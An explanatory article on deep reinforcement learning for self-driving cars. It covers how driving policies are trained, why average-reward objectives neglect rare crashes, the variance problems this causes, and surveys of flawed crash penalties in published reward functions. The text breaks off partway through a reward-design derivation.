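# Deep reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: why rare and dangerous situations are hard, and what safe-learning methods can do about them

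## How does a car learn to drive by reinforcement learning, and what counts as an undesirable situation?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Deep reinforcement learning stores that behaviour in a neural network, which can handle inputs as large as a camera image. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows that research on using it for driving has grown quickly over the past decade. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and Tesla both now state that they train with it. The method is attractive partly because it learns from consequences, and driving is a sequence of decisions in which each action changes what the car meets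 next. The drawback is that a program that learns about collisions by causing them cannot be trained on a public road.

### A left turn as a learning problem

In an unprotected left turn, no signal holds back the conflicting traffic, so the driver has to find a gap. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) uses a simple simulation of this turn. The ego vehicle (the car the program drives) starts 60 metres south of a crossroads and has 13 seconds to turn left and get at least 25 metres past the turning point. Other cars start at random positions and speeds, and traffic on the crossing road has right of way.

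An episode is one attempt, which ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. At each step, the program receives the state, which in this task describes the situation using features such as the position and velocity of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. It then picks an action (slow down, hold speed or speed up) using its policy, the rule that maps states to actions. The simulator moves every car forward and returns a reward, which is 1 for driving at top speed or arriving and −5 for a collision.

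The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get during learning. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision penalty of −5 ten steps ahead counts as about −3 now. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it counts as about −0.005, so training would barely favor braking early.

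The states, actions, rewards and discount factor form a Markov decision process when combined with the probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This is the standard formal model of the problem, as Kiran, Sobh and colleagues explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This assumption is harder to satisfy at real junctions, because the car cannot observe an oncoming driver's intentions or a cyclist hidden behind a van. Researchers call this a partially observable process, and a common remedy is to give the policy the last few seconds of observations along with the current one.

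Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected return over the $H$ steps of an episode:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{k+1}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the episodes the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. Much of the argument about safety concerns this average.

### How the policy improves

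Value-based methods learn a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the return to expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well from then on. The policy then simply takes the action with the highest number. Q-learning, the classic method, corrects its estimates after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Suppose the car is waiting at the junction and the current estimate for "speed up" is 2. It speeds up, receives no reward, and ends up in front of an oncoming car, where the best available action has an estimated value of −4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this step gives a value of 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 for speeding up. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 1.44. Over many repetitions, the effect of a crash spreads backwards, one step per update, to the decisions that led to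 it. Kiran and colleagues note that the proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and infinitely many visits to each entry.

A table of $Q$ values could not cover every traffic situation, so a deep Q-network (DQN) instead uses a neural network, which estimates $Q$ for new situations from those it was trained on. Two techniques keep the training stable. A replay memory stores past steps and supplies them in random order, so that the network does not learn from long runs of nearly identical moments. A second copy of the network provides the targets, and Cao and Yun refresh it only every 512 steps so that the targets do not shift with every update to the main network.

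Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from learned values. The network outputs a probability for each action, or a distribution over steering angles. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that preceded high returns and lowers the probability of the others. In its simplest form, this method is very noisy because it penalizes a sensible decision to wait if something unrelated goes wrong five seconds later. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise with a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return from each state. The algorithm then scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic estimated.

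Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that discourages large changes to the policy. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one and removes any benefit from moving the ratio outside a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2. If an action has probability 0.5, there is then no benefit to raising it above 0.6 in one round of updates. This stops a lucky batch of drives from changing the policy drastically. According to Li and colleagues, PPO and the related method soft actor-critic dominate recent research on motion planning.

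All of these algorithms have to explore, which means trying actions that currently look worse in case they turn out better. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability. In the left turn, the car will sooner or later accelerate into a gap that is too small. Because of this danger and the large number of episodes required, nearly all of this training has to happen in simulation.

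The simulator must also be closed-loop, meaning that other cars brake, yield or swerve in response to the ego vehicle. In an open-loop replay of recorded traffic, they follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes closed-loop feedback as essential for reinforcement learning. This follows from the formula for the return, since a policy can only learn from consequences that the simulator produces.

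Not all training happens in simulation. Alex Kendall, co-founder of the British company Wayve, recalls in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that the company began with a prototype that learned to drive in a day, with occasional corrections from a safety driver. Offline reinforcement learning requires no new driving because it learns from a fixed set of recorded drives. Its weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. An improved policy takes actions that the recorded drivers did not take, and the recordings don't show how those actions turn out.

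### Where the policy sits, and how it differs from imitation

Engineers have traditionally divided self-driving software into a chain of modules called the driving stack. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to identify lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Localisation locates the car on a map. Planning computes where the car should be over the next few seconds, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

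A learned policy can take over different amounts of the driving task. It can choose the manoeuvre, such as "go" or "wait", and leave the execution to a conventional controller. DQN suits this because there are few choices. A policy can also plan the trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, or issue steering and acceleration commands directly. Policy-gradient methods do better at issuing commands. Some designs layer two policies, one for the manoeuvre and one for the commands.

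End-to-end driving gives the learned policy the largest role, with a single network turning raw sensor input into a trajectory or control commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an industry shift towards this design. How much of the driving task the network handles affects safety. A policy that can only choose between "go" and "wait" cannot steer into the kerb, but it depends on the perception system to detect a motorcyclist. An end-to-end network can use details that a hand-designed interface would discard, but it gives engineers fewer places to check its work, which is why Waymo rejects purely end-to-end designs.

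Most end-to-end networks start with imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The developer records human driving and trains the network to reproduce it. This requires neither a reward function nor a simulator, and it yields a competent driver in ordinary traffic. One well-known problem is that small errors can grow. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car slightly off the lane centre. Human drivers were rarely in that position, so the car's next error is likely to be larger, and the errors grow until it leaves the road. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovering from it. The training score is also a poor guide to quality because it measures distance from the human trajectory, and a smooth trajectory can be just as far from it as one that brakes hard for no reason.

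The usual recipe is therefore imitation first and reinforcement learning second. In the second stage the policy drives, or proposes trajectories, and rewards score the results. The objective adds a leash:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of a drive $\tau$, $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $\Omega(\theta)$ typically measures how far the policy has moved from a reference such as the imitation-trained policy, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy from losing its driving skills as it is trained to increase reward, but it presumably also preserves some of the gaps in what the human drivers demonstrated.

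### What companies have disclosed

The most detailed industrial account is *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It describes a model that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and why, and outputs a trajectory of about six seconds. After training the model by imitation, NVIDIA applied a policy-gradient method that samples a group of outputs for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score combined three rewards: the quality of the explanation as judged by another AI model, the match between explanation and trajectory, and the quality of the trajectory.

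In closed-loop simulation, the finished system left the road 35% less often than a baseline that only predicted trajectories, and had 25% fewer close encounters. That comparison measures the combined effect of the written reasoning and the reinforcement learning. According to the paper's abstract, the reinforcement stage alone improved reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%, but neither figure measures crashes. NVIDIA also drove the system on city streets. But it presents the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, which carmakers can use to train smaller networks for their vehicles. It also supplies AlpaGym, a tool for closed-loop reinforcement learning in its simulator. There is no record of the method being used in any particular car on sale.

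According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. On the road, each trajectory the software proposes passes through an independent validation layer, which Waymo says checks it against physical limits and traffic law. In these accounts, Waymo does not disclose the algorithm, the rewards, or any comparison with and without reinforcement learning. Its safety record reflects the whole system, including the validation layer, so it cannot count as evidence for the learning method alone.

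Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a human to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, which Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) dates to April, also mention a reinforcement learning stage. The two accounts are consistent if Tesla follows the usual practice of training by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reproduces the notes in full. In them, Tesla attributes better handling of small animals to training on harder examples and to added rewards for "proactive safety", and better handling of complex traffic lights to difficult cases from its customers' cars.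 The notes don't define those rewards or include measurements of the improvement.

In November 2026, Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions for version 15. The company did not give the starting figure, as Nedelea pointed out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The claim also does not link the improvement to reinforcement learning.

The evidence on other companies is weaker. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto co-wrote Yang, Lu and colleagues' *WorldRFT*, a paper on refining a planner by reinforcement learning. This shows that the company is interested in the technique, but not that its cars use it. Wayve's system that learned to drive in a day was an early prototype, so it is little guide to how the company trains its software now.

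### Three kinds of undesirable situation

The difficult cases in these accounts differ in kind, and a policy can handle one kind well and another badly.

Some undesirable situations begin with a rare act by another road user. Waymo gives the example of a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway, and its announcement of a new simulator (Waymo, 2026) shows its software evading a vehicle driving the wrong way. The ego vehicle may have done nothing wrong, and the objects in view are ordinary, but an event this rare may not appear in the training data at all, leaving the software with no experience of it.

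Other undesirable situations are states in which harm is already close, whatever the cause. Engineers often measure this by time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. The cause may be ordinary, such as a left turn begun half a second too late. The policy then needs skills that smooth driving never exercises, such as choosing between braking hard and clearing the junction. A policy that drives well rarely reaches these states, so it gets little training in those skills.

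A scene can also be unlike the training data even when no collision is likely. Waymo describes a burning vehicle on the road ahead, with a free lane beside it. The time to collision would indicate no danger, and a policy that uses only geometry would drive past the flames. An ordinary policy network produces an action for any input and gives no reliable warning when the input is unfamiliar.

The categories overlap. Driving the wrong way is a rare act that becomes an imminent collision within seconds, and headlights in the wrong place may also be unfamiliar to the car. The categories still need different remedies. More simulated examples can help with rare acts that somebody has thought to simulate, but in a scene nobody anticipated, the car has to recognize that it doesn't know how to respond.

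### The charge against reinforcement learning

Cao and Yun argued in 2022 that research on reinforcement learning for driving had focused on reward and neglected safety. They wrote that studies reported how much reward their policies collected but rarely how often the cars crashed. They proposed counting collisions, successful trips and freezing (stopping or crawling out of excess caution) alongside total reward. Their claim is broader than their evidence, since they cite two studies for the point about reward. They also concede that researchers usually build safety into the reward function. Their criticism is best read as being about measurement, because total reward can rise while the crash rate stays high, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell.

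That complaint is somewhat less justified now. The rewards that Yang and colleagues list in 2026 routinely include collisions, time to collision and leaving the drivable area, and common benchmarks score the same things.

Other critics object to the objective itself, and better reporting would not address their objection. They argue that an average cannot express a safety requirement. For example, one policy might wait at every left turn, while another saves two seconds each time but crashes once in 100,000 turns. The formula for the best policy ranks them only by mean return, so the second policy wins if the reward for the saved seconds adds up to more than the penalty for the crash. The formula sets no limit on the crash rate, even if nobody would accept that rate for any saving of time.

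## Why does maximising average reward neglect rare crashes?

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued mathematically that reinforcement learning cannot ensure safety by itself, whatever the penalty for a crash. If the penalty is small, a reckless policy can still earn the highest average reward, as in the left-turn example. A penalty large enough to prevent that makes the average so noisy that the learner can hardly estimate it.

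### How large the penalty must be

Their example is a policy that learns to overtake. An episode's return is $-r$ if there is an accident. Otherwise it is between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly. If accidents happen with probability $p$, they lower the average return by about $pr$.

Suppose a completed overtake earns 1, an abandoned one earns −1, and the crash penalty $r$ is 100, a hundred times the reward for a completed overtake. If a policy crashes in one overtake out of 1,000, the crashes lower its average reward by only 0.1. Each extra percentage point of completed overtakes raises the average by 0.02, so about five extra points offset the crashes. A policy that never crashes and completes 80% of its overtakes averages 0.60, while one that completes 86% and crashes once in 1,000 averages 0.62. The second policy is therefore the correct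 choice for a learner that maximises average reward, even though it crashes.

To see what penalty would reverse this, take the worst policy that never crashes, which abandons every overtake and averages −1. A policy that crashes with probability $p$ and otherwise drives perfectly averages $(1-p) - pr$. The crash-free policy wins when

$$r > \frac{2-p}{p} \approx \frac{2}{p}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the condition as $r \gg 1/p$, though in this set-up a penalty of about $2/p$ is enough. They suggest an accident probability of $10^{-9}$, which would require a penalty of about two billion.

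This worst-case figure assumes that taking risks can raise the ordinary return from its minimum of −1 to its maximum of 1. If the risky policy gains only 0.01 per episode, a penalty of $0.01/p$ cancels the gain. The worst-case penalty also makes abandoning every overtake better than any policy that crashes with probability $p$ or more, so a learner that has not yet found a safer way to overtake does best by not overtaking at all.

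Human crash rates suggest realistic values for $p$. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated, in which two streams of traffic merge across each other, covers about 400 metres. If each episode covers that distance, the national rate is one crash in two million episodes and the San Francisco rate is one in 62,000. A car that drives about as well as people do would therefore have a $p$ of around one in a million.

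### A large penalty makes the average noisy

Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper shows what such a penalty does to the variance of the return $R$, a measure of how widely returns scatter around their mean. Variance equals the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the mean square, and the other episodes can only add to it. The mean return lies between $-pr-(1-p)$ and $-pr+(1-p)$, so its square is at most $(pr+1-p)^2$. Subtracting gives

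$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2.$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small and $r$ is at least $1/p$, because the first term is then far larger than the second.

If $p = 10^{-6}$ and $r = 10^7$, crashes lower the average by 10, more than any gain in ordinary driving could offset. The variance is about $10^{-6} \times 10^{14} = 10^8$, so the standard deviation is about 10,000. Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so estimating the average to within about 1 takes $10^8$ episodes. That is still a coarse estimate, because 1 is half the range of ordinary returns. Detecting a difference of 0.1, which was the value of five percentage points of completed overtakes, takes about $10^{10}$ episodes.

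With fewer episodes, the estimate usually makes the policy look safer than it is. A batch of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no crash, and its average then looks like that of a perfectly safe policy. Most of the remaining batches contain one crash, which lowers the average to about −1,000. No batch of that size produces an estimate close to the true value of about −10.

The noise passes straight into learning. The basic policy-gradient estimate for one episode is

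$$\hat\nabla = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where the sum points in the direction that makes the chosen actions more likely, and the return $R$ scales it. Dividing every reward by $10^7$ would make the numbers smaller, but it would shrink the useful differences by the same factor. Subtracting a baseline, such as the critic's estimate, normally helps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the baseline has to be estimated from the same rare crashes, so the noise moves there instead. The clipping in PPO does limit the damage from a batch that happens to contain a crash, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from that crash.

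*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) reports this kind of failure in simulated robots, where the rare events were far more common than road crashes. Whenever a four-legged robot moved faster than a set speed, it had a 5% chance of damage, which carried a large penalty. Staying below that speed gave the higher average return, but an ordinary policy-gradient method learned to go faster, and its average return fell sharply after about 750 rounds of training. In another task, 2% of episodes offered a large bonus for running at double the usual speed, and the same method settled on a policy that ignored the bonus.

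In these failures, the learner missed the right behaviour even though it had the higher average reward, unlike in the overtaking example with $r = 100$, where reckless driving had the higher average. Bad luck in sampling was only part of the cause. When Paul and colleagues ran every case in every round and weighted each by its exact probability, the learner did better than with ordinary sampling, but still worse than with a method that deliberately showed the robot the rare event about half the time.

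### The curse of rarity

In Lemma 3 the noise comes from the crashes, but Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute it to the rest of the driving data. They argue that nearly all driving data contain almost no information about safety and obscure the small part that does. Their analysis covers deep learning in general, including the networks that recognise objects and predict what other drivers will do.

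In their model, each piece of training data yields a gradient $Y$, the change it would make to the network's parameters. The learner averages many of these. Liu and Feng divide the data into normal events and critical events, with $\rho$ (rho) as the probability that an event is critical. They assume that the gradients from normal events cancel out on average. A learner could then replace every normal gradient with zero and still get the right answer on average. Their Theorem 1 compares the variance of the two estimates:

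$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all data}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical events only}).$$

If one event in a million is critical, normal driving multiplies the variance by at least a million. The paper describes this growth as exponential in rarity because it defines rarity as $-\log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of events that are critical. In terms of $\rho$ itself, the growth is proportional to $1/\rho$.

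The factor depends on a further assumption: the squared size of a gradient is independent of whether the event is critical. Critical events then supply only a share $\rho$ of the mean squared gradient $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. With $\mu$ for the true average gradient, the proof for each parameter is one line:

$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2\bigr).$$

The left side is the variance with critical events only, and the bracket on the right is the variance with all the data.

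Liu and Feng say that independence holds roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. But at that stage a car that cannot yet stay in its lane still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, so the normal gradients do not cancel. They come closer to cancelling once the policy has mastered ordinary driving, when the parameters are no longer random. The two assumptions therefore suit different stages of training. Liu and Feng rightly note that rarity can inflate the variance even if neither assumption holds exactly, but the factor of $1/\rho$ depends on them.

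Independence also fails if a crash carries a penalty of $10^7$. The few crash gradients are then so large that they supply nearly all of $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, so discarding the normal data hardly reduces the noise. Raising a modest penalty stops the signal from crashes being lost among millions of ordinary moments, but a huge penalty makes the estimate noisy in another way, because it then depends on how many crashes the batch happens to contain.

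The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because a safer policy meets fewer critical events and so has less to learn from just when the remaining errors are hardest to find. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found a related weakness outside driving. They built three environments in which a few situations were very common and most were rare, and standard deep reinforcement learning did poorly on the rare ones. Changes to the objective and to the agent's memory affected how well it coped, which suggests that performance depends on more than how often an event occurs.

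The critical events used for training must include cases in which the car avoided a crash as well as the crashes themselves, as Liu and Feng (2022) explained in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper. Imagine 1,000 left turns in which an oncoming car appears too close. The policy brakes in 900 of them and crashes in 180. It accelerates in the other 100 and crashes in 80. Braking is the better choice, with a crash rate of 20% against 80%. If the training data contained only the 260 crashes, both actions would always end in the full penalty, and a critic would value them equally. A simple tally would make braking look worse, with 180 crashes against 80.

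Near misses supply the missing comparison. They are also more common than crashes, which makes $\rho$ larger and the noise smaller. However, Liu and Feng point out that much of a crash recording may be uneventful until another vehicle does something dangerous, and the uneventful part belongs with the normal data. Separating it from the critical moments is hard, and they leave this as an open problem.

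### Does every learner need 1/p episodes?

If accidents have probability $p$ per episode, a learner waits on average $1/p$ episodes to see one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues infer that any algorithm that optimises expected return needs at least that many episodes, and that better numerical techniques cannot solve the problem. They propose learning only the strategic choices, such as whether to give way, and leaving safety to fixed constraints outside the learned part.

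*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a paper on language models, makes the claim more precise. It proves that if reward is zero except on an event of probability $\varepsilon$, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single policy-gradient sample is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof also holds when the rare reward is a penalty. If a crash happens once in a million episodes, the ratio is at most 1/1,000. Averaging $n$ samples improves it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal matches the noise only after about a million episodes.

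The bound holds for a learner that drives in natural traffic and receives no signal until it crashes. Even then, $p$ is the crash probability of the current policy. A beginner crashes constantly, so its first improvements take little driving, and later ones take more as the policy gets safer. But a beginner meets dangers that other people cause, such as a driver on the wrong side of the road, no more often than an expert does.

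A simulator can make rare events happen more often than they do in reality. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) does this with importance sampling, which gives the rare event less weight to compensate for its higher frequency. If an event has a true probability $\varepsilon$ and the simulator produces it with probability $\hat\varepsilon$, the learner keeps the average correct by multiplying what it learns from the event by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$, and what it learns from normal steps by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$.

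This can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose that the one-in-a-million crash with a penalty of $10^7$ always follows from an event that the simulator can switch on, and that the simulator switches it on in half of all episodes. Each crash then has a weight of two millionths and contributes −20. The standard deviation falls from 10,000 to about 10, so estimating the average to within 1 takes about 100 episodes instead of $10^8$.

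Frank and colleagues tested their method on small random problems in which the rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step. They compared it with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which, like Q-learning, updates each estimate from the estimate for the next state. The ordinary method's estimates were worse even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience. In a larger test, they simulated a telecommunications network whose links each failed about once in four years. Their algorithm set the simulated failure rate to about once every 54 days per link, and it converged much faster.

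However, the method requires the true probability of the event, and if that figure is ten times too high, the event gets ten times too much weight. It also assumes that the event is independent of what the agent does, which is roughly true of a wrong-way driver but not of a collision caused by the ego vehicle's own late turn. Frank and colleagues only estimated the value of a fixed policy, which is easier than improving one. Later methods search for or generate dangerous situations, so the rare event does not have to be specified in advance.

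Another answer is to accept the bound and run enough episodes in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. One machine with eight graphics processors simulates 42 years of driving per hour, and training covered 1.6 billion km. At the human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, that distance would include 2,000 crashes. It is also about ten times the distance that Liu and Feng give for one fatal crash among human drivers. Running $1/p$ episodes is therefore feasible for ordinary collisions. The trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

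More simulated driving doesn't guarantee better results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's approach with a single processor and two smaller networks, neither of which matched Gigaflow's overall scores. One network trained on 630 simulated years of driving and the other on 57, yet the one with less experience had fewer collisions with vehicles on all three benchmarks. The networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience, but design evidently mattered more here than an elevenfold difference in driving time.

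A simulator can also only increase the frequency of dangers it contains. If no vehicle burns in simulation, a billion kilometres will not teach the policy about fires. Gigaflow's maps were synthetic, and its traffic consisted of copies of the learner. The rate of 17.5 years per incident was measured in that simulation, so comparing it with human crash rates on real roads would be a mistake.

The bound also assumes that the learner gets no information until an accident happens. But a one-in-a-million crash may be the end of a chain of fairly common steps, such as a short gap, a late reaction and a wet road. Suppose there are six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the previous one. A learner that can start from any step could estimate each probability to within 10% from about 900 trials, or 5,400 in all. Multiplying the six estimates gives the crash probability to within about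 25%. Getting the same accuracy by waiting for crashes would take around 17 million episodes.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves that temporal-difference learning can estimate the risk of a rare event from far less data than a plain average over complete runs. For an event with probability $p$, the plain average often requires about $1/p$ runs to give a reliable estimate. In the paper's examples, its error grew exponentially with the number of states. The data needed for temporal-difference learning grew no faster than the cube of that number, because the method combines its estimates for neighbouring states. So the claim that *any* learning algorithm needs $1/p$ episodes is too strong, at least for estimating risk.

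For that result, Cheng and Weare spread their starting points evenly over all the states, including those close to the rare event. When they drew the starting points from the states that the process naturally visits, the error grew exponentially again, and in the largest example the method usually failed to produce an answer. Recordings of ordinary traffic have the same problem because they contain very few moments close to a crash, but a simulator that can start an episode two seconds before a collision avoids it. The proof also covers only predicting risk under a fixed policy, in small problems with a separate entry for each state. Nobody has shown that the same saving holds for a neural network that is learning to drive.

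Graded danger signals apply the same idea to the reward. A penalty for a short time to collision gives the learner a signal at every near miss. If near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes, the learner gets a signal a thousand times as often. However, the policy now minimises the penalty rather than crashes themselves, and it may learn to do so in ways that don't make it safer.

### What discounting and exploration add

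The calculations so far ignored the discount factor, which shrinks a distant penalty further. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let their policy make ten decisions per second, so their merging manoeuvre lasts about 250 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at the end counts for only 8% of its penalty when the learner evaluates the opening decision. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it counts for about three millionths, and a penalty of $10^7$ shrinks to about 27. If a crash follows $k$ steps after the decision that caused it, the condition on the penalty becomes roughly

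$$r > \frac{2}{p\,\gamma^{k}}$$

for a gain that arrives immediately.

Many crashes result from errors in the last few seconds, where discounting reduces the penalty less. A crash five seconds ahead still counts for 61% of its penalty with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 8% with $\gamma = 0.95$. Discounting most affects early decisions, such as slowing down well before a blind junction. Raising $\gamma$ makes the car look further ahead, but it also makes the estimate noisier. Cheng and Weare note that smaller discount factors generally make prediction easier, since less of the uncertain future enters the estimate.

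Exploration adds a separate difficulty, because meeting a dangerous situation is only useful if the learner also tries the right response. Suppose the car in Cao and Yun's left turn made ten decisions per second and picked one of its three actions at random each time. To brake for one full second, it would have to choose braking ten times in a row, which happens once in 59,049 attempts. If the situation arises once in a million episodes, the learner would find the response about once in 59 billion episodes. This is a worst case, since a network that has learned to brake in ordinary traffic will probably brake here too. The estimate is more realistic for responses that ordinary driving never requires, such as swerving onto the hard shoulder.

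Random actions do cause crashes during training, but often ones that a competent driver would never get into, such as those caused by accelerating at random. Training usually reduces the randomness as the policy improves, and the car then stops entering narrow gaps, even though it could still learn from them.

However, a policy can sometimes become safer by training with less danger. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes a simulated highway driver trained with rules that intervened when its actions became unsafe. The interventions also served as a training signal, so the policy learned about danger without crashing. With the rules switched off for testing, it kept a minimum gap of 1.69 seconds to the car ahead in a critical scenario, compared with 1.53 seconds for a policy trained without them. The difference was much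 larger for small networks. The small network trained with the rules had no collisions, while the one trained without them crashed in every test scenario.

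## Do the rewards used in research make crashing costly enough?

A crash penalty can be too small to discourage reckless driving, or so large that the learner can no longer estimate its average reward. Most published reward functions make the penalty too small. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked, and in seven of those nine the crash had the higher return.

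### Eight checks on a reward function

That comparison is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A designer can make it before any training starts, but some of the others, such as the search for loopholes, involve watching what trained policies do. A reward function has a definite fault if it

- rewards a style of driving instead of results, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same (unsafe reward shaping);
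- ranks two drives in an order that nearly everyone would reverse;
- accepts a higher risk of crashing than people do;
- contains a loophole that a policy can learn to exploit.

The other four checks look for warning signs: the reward omits an outcome that matters, it counts an outcome twice, the designer tuned it by trial and error, or the publication describes the problem incompletely. Most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested failed the first three checks.

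Designers shape rewards because a learner that gets a reward only on arrival has very little to learn from. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre or for overtaking. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One safe form of shaping gives a reward when the car reaches a more promising state and takes it back when the car returns to the earlier one, so driving in circles earns nothing. None of the closely examined papers that used shaping discussed a guarantee of this kind.

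All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained car drove acceptably. This may explain why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would have noticed them. But trial and error also fits the reward to one algorithm in one simulator, and nobody knows how the reward will work elsewhere.

### A crash against a parked car

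CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, came with a reward function that gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501, including small terms for speed and lane position, while a parked car scores 0. The reward for CIRL, a 2018 system, deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but it adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car regains those 100 points in a sixth of a second.

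These calculations depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and they leave out discounting. But the smallest gap among the seven is about 500 points, so other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the order. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A reward function can rank the parked car above the crash and still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the mix of successful drives and crashes that has the same average return as not driving. If $p$ is the share of drives that succeed, the indifference point satisfies

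$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of successes per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

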